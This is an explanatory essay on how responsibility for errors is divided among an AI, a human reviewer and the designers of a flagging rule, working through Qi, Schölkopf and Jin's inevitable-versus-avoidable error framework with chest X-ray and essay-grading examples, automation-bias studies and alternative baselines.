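# Inevitable and avoidable errors in human-AI decisions: how responsibility is divided among the AI, the human reviewer and the designers of the flagging rule

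## How an AI shares decisions with a human reviewer, and what "responsible" can mean

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to make many decisions often split the work between the AI and a person. The AI settles the cases in which its output is clear-cut and passes the rest to a human reviewer. Fraud-detection teams already work this way, and radiologists are debating it for chest X-rays. When such a system makes a mistake, it is often unclear who should be held responsible, since the reviewer may never have seen the case. In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) proposed assigning responsibility according to whether the person, deciding alone, would have made the same error. They call the error inevitable if so and avoidable if not. The comparison depends on exactly how the AI and the person divide the work, as one of their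 examples, a system for reading chest X-rays, shows.

### One X-ray through the system

The system sorts chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "normal". A neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples, uses the image to estimate the probability p that the patient has pneumonia. The designers fix two thresholds in advance, a lower one l and an upper one u. If p is above u, the system reports pneumonia. If p is below l, it reports a normal image. Otherwise, it flags the image, meaning that it leaves the decision to a doctor.

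Suppose, for illustration, that the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.8, and the network outputs p = 0.55 for a patient's X-ray. Because this falls between the thresholds, a doctor examines the image and makes the diagnosis. If p had been 0.93, the system would have recorded pneumonia, and if it had been 0.06, she would have gone home with a normal result. No doctor would have seen the image in either case. "Confident" here means only that p is close to 0 or 1, so the network can output 0.06 for a patient who does have pneumonia.

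Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, write any system of this kind as three parts: a model f, a flagging rule g and a human h. For a case x, the final decision is

f(x) if g(x) = 0

h(x) if g(x) = 1

When g = 0 the model decides, and when g = 1 the human does. In the X-ray system, g(x) = 1 exactly when p lies between the thresholds.

The human may also know things that the model does not. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the person an extra input z, such as the results of further medical tests, so h(x) becomes h(x, z). *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys alternatives to using a pair of thresholds for g. Designers can put a filter in front of the model to hold back images unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a sensor has broken.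 They can also train a single model that has "no answer" among its possible outputs. Nobody can separate the part that diagnoses from the part that flags in such a model, so it makes little sense to blame one and excuse the other.

### Where flagging came from and where it is in use

Madras and colleagues trace the idea of letting a classifier decline a case back to C. K. Chow, who published on character recognition in 1957 and analysed the tradeoff between errors and rejections in 1970. A classifier that can decline its hardest cases makes fewer errors on the rest. In this older work, each rejection carries a fixed penalty, whatever happens to the case afterwards.

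Madras and colleagues objected that somebody still has to decide the refused case, and that this person makes mistakes too. Imagine a model for detecting melanoma that is unreliable on tumours without pigment. Going by confidence alone, it should send all of those to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the patient is better off with the model's shaky answer. They called their alternative "learning to defer" ("defer" is the usual research term for "flag"). The change comes down to one term in the quantity that training tries to make small, where "loss" is a number that grows as the answer gets worse:

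Rejection: sum over cases of (1 − g) × loss of model + g × fixed cost

Learning to defer: sum over cases of (1 − g) × loss of model + g × loss of human

Training now favours flagging cases where the human is likely to do better than the model. If the human's loss were the same on every case, the two methods would be equivalent.

However, learning to defer needs a human answer for every training case, as Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*. A team of fraud analysts that reviews perhaps 5% of purchases, and only the hard ones, doesn't have that data. The X-ray example uses a simpler approach, in which the AI defers when its confidence is low.

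Chest radiography is a fair example of how far practice had gone by 2026. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses a workflow in which the AI reports normal images by itself and radiologists read everything else. This system has only the lower threshold, because the AI never diagnoses disease by itself. The company Oxipit holds a European CE mark for a product of this type. UK law still forbids such autonomous reporting because a human must sign each report.

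Other hospital systems look similar but keep a person on every case. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* describes a Singapore polyclinic where an AI tool has sorted all chest X-rays since January 2025. Images the tool marks abnormal go to a radiologist the same day. A radiologist also reports on the ones marked normal, usually by the next day, so the flag affects only how soon a radiologist looks. Palomba and colleagues list deferring systems outside radiology, including ones for scoring sleep stages and for finding animals in wildlife photographs.

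### What the reviewer sees

In one design, the reviewer sees only the flagged case. In another, she also sees the model's answer. Her decision is h(x) in the first design and h(x, f(x)) in the second. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin describe the second design in their general account, but their X-ray experiment is closer to the first. A second, stronger neural network took the place of a human doctor, and they mention no step at which it received the first network's output.

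What reviewers are told about a model affects how often they err. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photographs from the Serengeti contained an animal. A model had flagged all 80 photographs for human review, and its answers were wrong for half of them. Participants did best, at 61.9% correct, when they were told only that the model had deferred. With no information about the model, they scored 58.4%. Seeing the model's answer lowered their accuracy overall because they did worse on the photographs that the model had got wrong. On those, people who saw the answer but not the deferral scored 41.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing at random.

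Hiding the model's answer seems safer than showing it, but it does not put the reviewer back in the position of someone working without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure from one or more of three causes, including pneumonia. On diagnoses that the AI had mostly got wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time with no AI and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. When the screen instead told them that the model was deferring to them, they were correct 55% of the time. The gap between 55% and 62% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Clinicians who saw the deferral message failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31%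 without AI.

The clinicians could still see the AI's predictions for the other conditions, which may explain part of the effect, and they were answering a survey rather than treating patients. Still, in the two experiments, learning that a model had deferred made the volunteers more accurate and made the clinicians miss more. A doctor may therefore decide differently on a flagged X-ray than she would if she read every X-ray herself.

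Some designs fall in between. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists and compared showing them AI findings at the start with doing so only after they had made a provisional reading. In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) treat disclosure as a separate decision for each case. They estimate the reviewer's expected error with and without the extra information, and disclose it only where it is expected to reduce error enough to justify using part of a limited budget. The designers of such a system choose both which cases the reviewer gets and what she sees.

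### The people involved

These systems typically involve three human parties. The reviewer decides the flagged cases. The designers build the flagging rule and set its thresholds. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. It staffs the review and may do part of the designers' job by adjusting the thresholds itself.

Responsibility for errors is unsettled even in ordinary practice. Nash and colleagues report that the instructions for commercial radiology AI typically make the health professional who uses the device responsible for all resulting decisions. This rule is hard to apply to an image that no professional looked at. Some people would hold the manufacturer responsible for errors on such images, and others the hospital trust that deployed the system.

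### Four senses of "responsible"

People who disagree about who is responsible may mean different things by "responsible". *What's my role?* (2024) draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's classic division of the senses of responsibility, and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) sets out a version for AI with four main senses. Each sense fits a different question about a patient whose pneumonia goes undiagnosed.

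*Causal responsibility* for an error belongs to whatever helped bring it about. If the network outputs 0.06 and the patient goes home untreated, that output is a cause. So is the designers' choice of 0.2 as the lower threshold, because with a threshold of 0.05 the image would have gone to a doctor. Neither fact shows that anyone did anything wrong.

*Moral responsibility*, in the sense that matters most here, means deserving blame. Two doctors might each miss the pneumonia in a flagged image, one because the shadow was too faint to see even after careful study, and the other because he signed the report without opening the file. Both contributed to the error, but only the second deserves blame. Ignorance is not always an excuse. In *What does it say about me*, Greenberg gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug to an allergic patient because she neglected to find out about the allergy.

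A person has *role responsibility* for something when it is their job. The doctor assigned to review flagged images has role responsibility for them even in a week without errors. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* distinguishes mere tasks from moral and legal duties, and holds that an AI system can have only mere tasks.

*Legal liability* concerns who must pay compensation, obey a court order or face punishment. A hospital may have to compensate a patient for a mistake by a doctor it employs, even if its managers did nothing to cause the mistake.

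Researchers disagree about how these senses connect. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* treats causal responsibility as a necessary condition of both moral responsibility and legal liability. *What's my role?* allows for vicarious responsibility without any causal contribution, as in the hospital example. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) goes further and accepts that some moral responsibility, such as the kind that follows from social norms and expectations, need not involve causation. The dispute matters most for a party whose failure to act made no difference to the outcome. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin use "responsibility" and "blameworthiness" without tying either word to one of the four senses, so it is unclear which sense their conclusions need.

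### Counterfactuals and structural causal models

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened had something been different, such as "Had the system flagged this X-ray, the doctor would have found the pneumonia." Nobody can observe whether this is true, because the system did not flag the X-ray. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin reason about such statements with structural causal models. A structural causal model consists of equations, each giving the value of one variable in terms of others, and background variables whose values come from outside the model and follow a probability distribution.

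For the X-ray system, two equations are enough:

G = 1 if 0.2 ≤ P ≤ 0.8, and otherwise G = 0

Y = (1 − G) × M + G × H

P is the network's probability and G records whether the system flags the image. M is the network's answer, which is P rounded to 1 (pneumonia) or 0 (normal). H is the answer the doctor would give for this image, and Y is the final decision. P and H are the background variables. The equations run in one direction only, so changing P can change G, but forcing G to take a different value does not change P.

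Suppose a patient has pneumonia but the X-ray gets P = 0.06. Then G = 0 and M = 0, so Y = 0, a false "normal". To work out whether a flag would have prevented the error, we first infer what we can about the background variables from what happened. We know P, but we can't infer anything about H from the final decision because H was multiplied by zero. We then replace the first equation with G = 1, leave everything else unchanged, and recompute the decision, which is now Y = H. If doctors find the pneumonia in eight out of ten images like this one, the flag would have prevented the error with probability 0.8, which is the most we can conclude from the model about this patient.

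The opposite question, whether the AI would have been right where the doctor was wrong, is easier to answer. Suppose another patient with pneumonia gets P = 0.55, the system flags the image, and the doctor wrongly answers "normal". If the system had decided alone, G would have been 0 and Y would have equalled M, which is 1. We know the network would have been right because its output is on file. Palomba and colleagues build their analysis around this imbalance. A team evaluating its own system can often run the model on every case, but it has human answers only for the cases the system flagged.

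These two equations also assume that H is the same whether the doctor receives a flagged image or reads every image unaided. The experiments by Bondi and colleagues and Jabbour and colleagues suggest otherwise. A more realistic model would let H depend on whether there is a flagging system and, if the doctor sees the network's answer, also on M.

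## The definitions of inevitable and avoidable errors, and the rule built on them

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin first measure how blameworthy a whole system is by how much more often it errs than the person would alone. They then sort its individual errors into types and name who is responsible for each. In both steps, they compare the system with a *human-only baseline*, an imagined version of the same workplace in which the person decides every case without the AI.

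### How blameworthy a system is

The degree of blameworthiness of the joint system, meaning the AI and the person together, is

max(0, P(error | joint system) − P(error | human only))

Both probabilities come from the same structural causal model. For the X-ray system, each setting of the background variables represents one possible patient, and P(error | joint system) is the probability that a randomly drawn patient gets a wrong diagnosis. To find P(error | human only), an analyst replaces the equation for the final decision with Y = H and recomputes the diagnoses for the same patients.

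Suppose a hospital X-rays 1,000 patients. A doctor reading every image would misdiagnose 100 of them, and the joint system misdiagnoses 130. The joint system's degree of blameworthiness is 0.13 − 0.10 = 0.03. If it misdiagnosed 80, the difference would be −0.02, which the formula sets to zero. A system that makes fewer errors than the doctor is therefore blameless by this measure, but further improvement doesn't lower its score.

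Having a doctor read everything is also expensive, so Qi, Schölkopf and Jin add a version that discounts the blame where the joint system saves effort. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) had already given a formula for such a discount in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They multiply the difference in probability by (N − c)/N, where c is the extra cost of the alternative and a larger N makes that cost count less. If c is 30 and N is 100, a blameworthiness of 0.03 falls to 0.021. If N is 1,000, it falls only to 0.0291. The formula does not fix N, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the size of the discount is partly subjective.

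All of this concerns a choice between two ways of organising the work. In a hospital, the deployer usually makes that choice, but does not appear in the rule for individual errors.

### Sorting the errors

An error of the joint system is inevitable if it also occurs in the human-only baseline, and avoidable if it doesn't. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin then divide the inevitable errors according to whether the AI flagged the case, and assign responsibility as follows:

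| Type of error | Would the person alone have made it? | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitable, flagged | Yes | The human who made the decision |
| Inevitable, unflagged | Yes | The AI and the designers of the flagging rule |
| Avoidable | No | The AI and the designers of the flagging rule |

They offer this as an alternative to Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing up a joint result. They think Shapley values put too much blame on whoever contributed most.

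Suppose three patients have pneumonia and the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.8, as before. The network outputs 0.55 for Anna, so the system flags her X-ray, and the doctor wrongly calls it normal. The doctor would have given the same answer if she had been reading every image herself, so the error is inevitable, and she is responsible for it. The network outputs 0.06 for Ben and for Carla, so the system flags neither X-ray, and both patients go home untreated. The shadow on Ben's image is so faint that the doctor would have missed it too, so the error in his case is inevitable. She would have spotted Carla's, so the error in her case is avoidable. The AI and the designers are responsible for both errors.

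The table has no row for errors that are avoidable and flagged. When the AI flags a case, the doctor decides it, just as she does in the baseline. If she decides it the same way in both, any mistake she makes on a flagged case also occurs in the baseline and counts as inevitable. (The experiments on automation bias in the previous section give some reason to doubt that she would decide it the same way.)

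As long as the doctor's decisions don't depend on the flag, anyone can apply the rule without knowing what she would have decided alone. She is responsible for errors in cases the AI flagged, and the AI and the designers are responsible for errors in the rest. So whether an error was inevitable or avoidable never changes who is responsible. The distinction is still useful for deciding what to fix, since flagging Carla's X-ray would have got her treated and flagging Ben's would not.

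The distinction also connects the rule to the measure of blameworthiness. Some errors in the baseline don't occur in the joint system, because the AI gets the case right where the doctor would have got it wrong. Call these averted errors. Then, counting cases:

joint system's errors = inevitable + avoidable

human-only errors = inevitable + averted

difference = avoidable − averted

Inevitable errors cancel out and add nothing to the blameworthiness of the system as a whole, but the rule still makes somebody responsible for each one.

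### Why the AI is responsible for errors that a flag would not have prevented

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin concede that it seems wrong to hold the AI responsible for not raising a flag in cases like Ben's, where a flag would have made no difference to the diagnosis. They answer that blame here should depend on a set of probabilities "aligned with responsible AI standards" rather than on real-world probabilities. Under those standards, an AI should always consider the possible benefit of asking a person.

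Ben gets the wrong diagnosis with or without the flag, so the real-world comparison gives a difference of zero in his case. But when the network produced its answer, it had no information showing that the doctor would miss this particular shadow. Suppose doctors find the pneumonia in eight out of ten images that look like Ben's to the network. An AI that calculated the benefit of asking would have estimated that, if the patient had pneumonia, a flag would cut the probability of error from 1 to 0.2. By that estimate, not flagging was just as bad for Ben as for Carla.

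People often judge each other in this way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner mention a driver who has had several beers and believes that an accident is unlikely. They would ignore his estimate and use a more appropriate one when deciding how much to blame him for hitting a pedestrian.

The argument depends on how much the AI could expect a person to add. If doctors rarely find pneumonia in images like Ben's, the expected benefit of asking is small. A well-designed system might also weigh that benefit against the doctor's limited time and reasonably leave a case unflagged. It would have met the standard as Qi, Schölkopf and Jin word it, but their rule would still make it responsible for the error.

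### The pneumonia study

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin tested the rule on 5,863 chest X-rays labelled "pneumonia" or "normal". A small neural network served as the AI and flagged images by the two-threshold method described earlier. ResNet-18, a stronger network with 18 layers, stood in for the doctor.

Using a network as the doctor makes the experiment reproducible. It also makes the baseline easy to observe, because the researchers can run ResNet-18 on every image, including those that the small network decided. They then counted the joint system's errors:

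- 2 inevitable errors that the small network had flagged
- 83 inevitable errors that it had not flagged
- 73 avoidable errors

That makes 158 errors. Under the rule, the AI and the designers are responsible for 156 of them, or 99%, and the human is responsible for 2.

This lopsided result doesn't show that the reviewer did well, because the number of errors attributed to her depends on how many images the system flags for her. She would be responsible for none if it flagged no images, and for every remaining error if it flagged them all. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin don't report how many images were flagged or what thresholds they used.

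They suggest that a better-calibrated network and a better flagging rule could reduce the responsibility for the 83 unflagged inevitable errors. (A network is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the images to which it gives a probability of 0.9 show pneumonia.) But if the designers adjusted the thresholds so that the system flagged all 83, ResNet-18 would still get them all wrong. Responsibility would pass from the AI and the designers to the human, but no diagnosis would change. Flagging the 73 images behind the avoidable errors, however, would correct all 73 errors.

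No doctor took part, and this probably affects how many errors count as inevitable. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin attribute the inevitable errors to difficult images unlike the training data. Another possible explanation is that two neural networks tend to make the same mistakes. In experiments with ordinary photographs and silhouettes, *Beyond accuracy* (2020) found that the errors of different image-recognition networks overlapped even more than those of different people. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) also found that networks make similar mistakes to each other but different ones from people. If the same is true of X-rays, a real doctor would have caught some of the 83 errors, and those would count as avoidable. The AI and the designers would still be responsible for them, but more flagging would look much more worthwhile.

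A real doctor would also make mistakes that ResNet-18 doesn't. The people in the 2023 study were less accurate than the networks overall. But they did better on some kinds of image, including those on which the networks had low confidence, which are the ones this kind of system flags.

### Blameworthiness in the pneumonia study

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin don't report the difference in error probability that their definition calls for. They use the F1-score, a common measure of how well a classifier finds the cases it is looking for. It combines precision, the share of pneumonia diagnoses that are correct, with recall, the share of pneumonia cases that the system finds. It can be written as

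F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + number of errors)

where TP is the number of pneumonia cases correctly diagnosed. ResNet-18 alone scored 0.896 and the joint system scored 0.831. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin treat the drop of 0.065 as an indication of the joint system's blameworthiness. At least this compares the system with the right baseline. But normal images that the system reads correctly don't appear in the formula, so a drop in F1 isn't a rise in the probability of error.

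The rise can be estimated. With 158 errors, an F1-score of 0.831 implies about 388 correctly diagnosed pneumonia cases. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin don't state how many images they tested the system on, but this number fits the collection's standard test set. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia* describes that set as 624 images from children aged one to five, 390 showing pneumonia and 234 normal. If they used it, the joint system got about 25% of the images wrong. The same calculation for ResNet-18 gives about 90 errors, or 14%. The blameworthiness as defined would then be about 0.11, well above the reported 0.065.

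The estimate can be checked against the error counts. ResNet-18's 90 errors would consist of the 85 inevitable ones and about 5 that the small network averted. Subtracting 5 from the 73 avoidable errors leaves 68, which is 11% of 624.

On the same assumption, almost all of the joint system's errors were false alarms. It would have missed only one or two of the 390 pneumonia cases but wrongly reported pneumonia in about two thirds of the normal images. Its typical error would then be to diagnose a healthy child with pneumonia, and cases like those of Ben and Carla, who went home untreated, would be unusual.

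Two doctors labelled the images, and a third checked the labels in the test set. It is unclear whether they used any clinical evidence beyond the images. If a real doctor had read the images for the baseline, some of her "errors" might have been disagreements with the doctors who labelled them.

### Where the paper contradicts its own rule

In their conclusion, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin divide the *avoidable* errors into flagged and unflagged ones, whereas their definition divides the inevitable ones. They also write there that the AI, the human or the designers may be responsible for an avoidable error, depending on whether the AI asked for help. Under the rule as they define it, the human is never responsible for an avoidable error. The definition is the version to rely on, because the pneumonia study follows it. Both the 2 flagged errors and the 83 unflagged ones in that study are inevitable.

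A remark just after the rule causes a similar problem. It states that for inevitable outcomes "the human ultimately bears responsibility", because human abilities limit what the system can do. Taken literally, this would make the human responsible for 85 of the 158 errors instead of 2. But the paper immediately defends blaming the AI for unflagged inevitable errors, so the remark presumably covers only flagged ones.

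They also describe inevitable errors as beyond the abilities of both the human and the AI, but their definition considers only whether the human would have made the same mistake without the AI. Anna's misdiagnosis counts as inevitable because the doctor would have made it without the AI, even though the network alone would have diagnosed her correctly, since 0.55 rounds up to 1. Somebody or something else may well have been able to prevent an error that is "inevitable" in this sense.

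### The essay-grading study

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin's other case study, which involves no flagging, uses a well-known set of essays in which American eighth-graders wrote to a local newspaper about whether computers are good for society. Two people graded each essay from 1 to 6. If their scores were the same or one point apart, the final score was the sum of the two. Otherwise, an expert decided the final score. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin replaced one of the graders with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and added its score to the remaining grader's.

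They then measured how well these new totals agreed with the original final scores, which they treated as the truth. The agreement was 0.478, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. They subtracted this from 1 and reported an "overall degree of blameworthiness" of 0.522. Since GPT-4 graded every essay, the AI never chose between deciding and asking for help, and the study doesn't count inevitable or avoidable errors.

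The agreement measure is quadratic weighted kappa. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, give the formula:

kappa = 1 − (sum of w × O) / (sum of w × E)

w = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

Here K is the number of possible scores, and the sums run over every pair of scores i and j. O is the number of essays that got i from one source and j from the other, and E is the number expected by chance. The weight w is proportional to the square of the gap between i and j, so a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement.

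Subtracting kappa from 1 therefore gives the ratio of the weighted disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The 0.522 means that the new totals disagreed with the original scores about half as much as unrelated scores would have. This ratio isn't the probability of an error, because it is greater than 1 when kappa is negative.

Ormerod, Malhotra and Jafari (2021), in *Automated essay scoring using efficient transformer-based language models*, report that the two original human graders of these 1,783 essays gave the same score 65.3% of the time and had a kappa of 0.721. Their disagreement rate was therefore 0.347, while 1 minus their kappa is 0.279.

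To calculate a probability of error, researchers would first have to decide what counts as an error. Rangel and Davalos tested the model GLM-5.2 on 1,000 essays from a successor to this dataset. Its probability of error is 52% if any difference from the human score counts as an error, and 6.4% if only a difference of two or more points does. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin's method would instead give the model a blameworthiness of 0.396.

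The other problem is that Qi, Schölkopf and Jin calculate the 0.522 without a human-only baseline, although the definition requires subtracting the errors that human graders would have made. Adding the original graders to the comparison wouldn't help. The "true" score is normally the sum of their two scores, so they can't be counted as wrong except on essays that went to the expert. Almost every error of the AI-assisted system would then count as avoidable, even though the two graders disagreed on about a third of the essays.

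A fairer test would compare the AI with another human grader. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, made this comparison on 350 essays from each of four sets, including the one that Qi, Schölkopf and Jin used. Two trained graders had scored the essays independently, so Sunkavalli could use the gap between their scores as a benchmark for the AI models' errors. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, were less accurate than a second human grader on three of the four sets. Replacing a grader with one of these models would probably have a positive degree of blameworthiness on those three sets, though smaller than a comparison with the "true" scores suggests.

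Newer models may have closed this gap. Rangel and Davalos measured a kappa of 0.748 between Claude Fable 5.1 and human scores on the successor dataset, where human graders have a kappa of 0.745 with each other. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin's method would give the model a blameworthiness of 0.252 and human graders 0.255. The model's kappa comes from only 50 essays, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.85.

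## Avoidable compared with what

An error is avoidable only in comparison with some other way of making the decision. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin's general formula for blameworthiness compares an action a with any reference action a′. They use the human-only baseline as a′ only when they turn to systems that flag cases. A hospital could instead compare against the AI working alone or the same system with different thresholds. Some avoidable errors would then count as inevitable, and vice versa.

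### Five kinds of error

Three questions largely settle how a case turns out. Would the AI alone have been right? Would the doctor alone have been right? Did the system flag the case? The answers give eight combinations:

| AI alone | Doctor alone | Flagged? | Final decision | Type of error | Responsible under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No | Right | None | |
| Right | Wrong | No | Right | None | |
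| Wrong | Right | No | Wrong | Avoidable | AI and designers |
| Wrong | Wrong | No | Wrong | Inevitable | AI and designers |
| Right | Right | Yes | Right | None | |
| Right | Wrong | Yes | Wrong, unless the AI's answer corrects her | Inevitable | Doctor |
| Wrong | Right | Yes | Right, unless the AI's answer misleads her | Avoidable | AI and designers |
| Wrong | Wrong | Yes | Wrong | Inevitable | Doctor |

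(The table assumes that the AI's answer never changes the doctor's mind when she already agrees with it.)

Five of the rows can end in an error. Carla, Ben and Anna from the previous section illustrate three of them, and David and Elena illustrate the other two. All five patients have pneumonia, the thresholds are again 0.2 and 0.8, and the doctor can now see the network's answer when she opens a flagged image.

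- Carla's X-ray (0.06) goes unflagged, though the doctor would have spotted the shadow.
- Ben's X-ray (also 0.06) goes unflagged, and the doctor would have missed the shadow too.
- David's X-ray gets 0.35. The system flags it with the answer "normal", and the doctor, who would have thought so anyway, agrees.
- Anna's X-ray gets 0.55. The system flags it with the answer "pneumonia", but the doctor takes the shadow for an old scar and overrules the network.
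- Elena's X-ray gets 0.40. On her own, the doctor would have diagnosed pneumonia. She sees the network's "normal" and changes her mind.

The definition handles Carla, Ben and David well enough. Anna and Elena are harder.

### Anna and Elena

The network alone would have diagnosed Anna correctly, but the error in her case still counts as inevitable. Under the rule, the doctor is responsible rather than the designers, even though the designers could have prevented the error by setting the upper threshold at 0.5.

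In every case of this kind, as long as the flag doesn't change how the reviewer decides, designers are responsible for errors that result from flagging too few cases, but not for errors that result from flagging too many.

Elena's error is avoidable, so the AI and the designers of the flagging rule are responsible for it. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin's reasons for this don't fit her case. They argue that avoidable errors "could have been prevented if the AI had flagged the case", but the AI did flag Elena's. They also refer to the AI "that made the decision", but here the doctor made it. Hiding the network's answer would have prevented the error. A different threshold wouldn't have, since the network would have called the image normal. If one team designed both the thresholds and the screen, the responsibility rule identifies the right people, but for the wrong reason. If two teams did, it may identify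 the wrong people.

According to Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, a person relies on an AI appropriately if she follows it when she was wrong and it is right, and ignores it when she was right and it is wrong. The doctor rejected correct advice about Anna and, with Elena, gave up her own correct reading to follow wrong advice. Both look like poor use of advice, yet under the rule she is responsible only for Anna's misdiagnosis. The rationale is that the AI made things worse for Elena, whereas Anna would have gone untreated even without it. That explains why the AI is responsible in Elena's case, but not why the doctor, who could have trusted her own reading, has no share of the responsibility.

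Errors like Elena's can't happen when the reviewer doesn't see the AI's answer, because her decision is then h(x), the same as in the human-only baseline. When she sees it, her decision is h(x, f(x)), which can differ from h(x). In the pneumonia study, reviewers apparently didn't see the AI's answers, so all 73 avoidable errors were like Carla's.

Hiding the AI's answer also means the doctor can't use it to correct her own mistakes. She may still react to the flag, as the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment seem to have done. If she does, some flagged errors could still be avoidable, but the AI's wrong answer wouldn't be the cause.

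### The same errors under five baselines

Suppose a hospital X-rays 1,000 patients. The doctor alone would misdiagnose 100 of them and the network alone would misdiagnose 60, so the AI is the more accurate of the two. The system flags 200 images and makes 75 errors. The hospital could compare it with any of these alternatives:

- The doctor reads everything, as in Qi, Schölkopf and Jin's baseline.
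- The network decides everything.
- The designers move the thresholds closer together, so that the system flags only 120 images.
- A second doctor also reads every flagged image, and the two settle on the right diagnosis whenever either would have found it.
- The best chest radiologist available reads everything.

The numbers below are invented. Each column on the right gives how many of the errors would not have occurred under that alternative.

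| Kind of error | Errors | Doctor alone | AI alone | Fewer flags | Second doctor | Best expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged, only doctor right (Carla) | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Unflagged, both wrong (Ben) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Flagged, both wrong (David) | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Flagged, only AI right (Anna) | 30 | 0 | 30 | 22 | 12 | 27 |
| Flagged, doctor misled (Elena) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
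| Total avoidable | | 20 | 30 | 22 | 20 | 62 |
| Total errors under the alternative | | 100 | 60 | 56 | 55 | 25 |

The number of avoidable errors ranges from 20 to 62 depending on what the system is compared with, even though the system and its mistakes stay the same. Twenty errors are avoidable compared with the doctor alone, and twenty are avoidable compared with adding a second doctor, but only three errors are in both groups.

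No error is avoidable compared with both the doctor alone and the AI alone. That would require a patient whom they would each have diagnosed correctly alone but misdiagnosed together. So when the hospital switches from one baseline to the other, all 20 avoidable errors become inevitable and 30 inevitable errors become avoidable. The other 25 errors stay inevitable because both the doctor and the AI were wrong.

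The choice of baseline also affects how blameworthy the whole system appears. Compared with the doctor alone, its degree of blameworthiness is zero, since it makes 75 errors and the doctor makes 100. It is 0.015 compared with the AI alone, and 0.019 compared with the system that flags fewer images. A hospital that compared the system only with the doctor would be satisfied with it, even though it makes more errors than the AI alone.

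Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. But where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse on average than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results allowed this second comparison, and results varied widely between experiments.

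That review leaves out simple classifiers like the X-ray network. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looked mostly at older kinds of AI and found the same pattern. Combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the shortfall depended on which was stronger. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people outperformed the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI where the AI was stronger.

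Few of these experiments tested anything like a system that flags cases, which may do better than one that gives advice on every case. In the 2026 review, people and AI working together came closer to outperforming either one alone when they divided the work. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, because the experiments with divided work may have differed from the others in other ways.

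### Counterfactual harm

Researchers who study harm have a concept close to that of an avoidable error. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the idea that an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. They define the harm done by action a, in a case x with outcome y, as

harm = sum over y* of P(y* under ā, given a, x and y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

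Here ā is a default action chosen for comparison, y* is an outcome it might have had, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person affected. The formula gives the expected amount by which she would have been better off under the default, ignoring the possibilities in which she would have been worse off.

Suppose U is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one, and the default is that the doctor decides alone. Each avoidable error then counts as a harm of 1 and every other case as 0, so the invented hospital's average harm is 20 / 1,000 = 0.02. Avoidable errors and counterfactual harm coincide here, but they differ under other choices. For instance, a patient may suffer more from untreated pneumonia than from a false alarm, and U can be set to reflect this, whereas a count of avoidable errors weights both equally.

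Harm also differs from the degree of blameworthiness, although both formulas contain a "max(0, …)". Blameworthiness compares overall error rates, so patients whom the AI saved from the doctor's mistakes offset patients it failed. Harm applies the max to each patient separately, so benefits to other patients don't offset the harm to Carla. The invented system has a blameworthiness of zero but a harm of 0.02.

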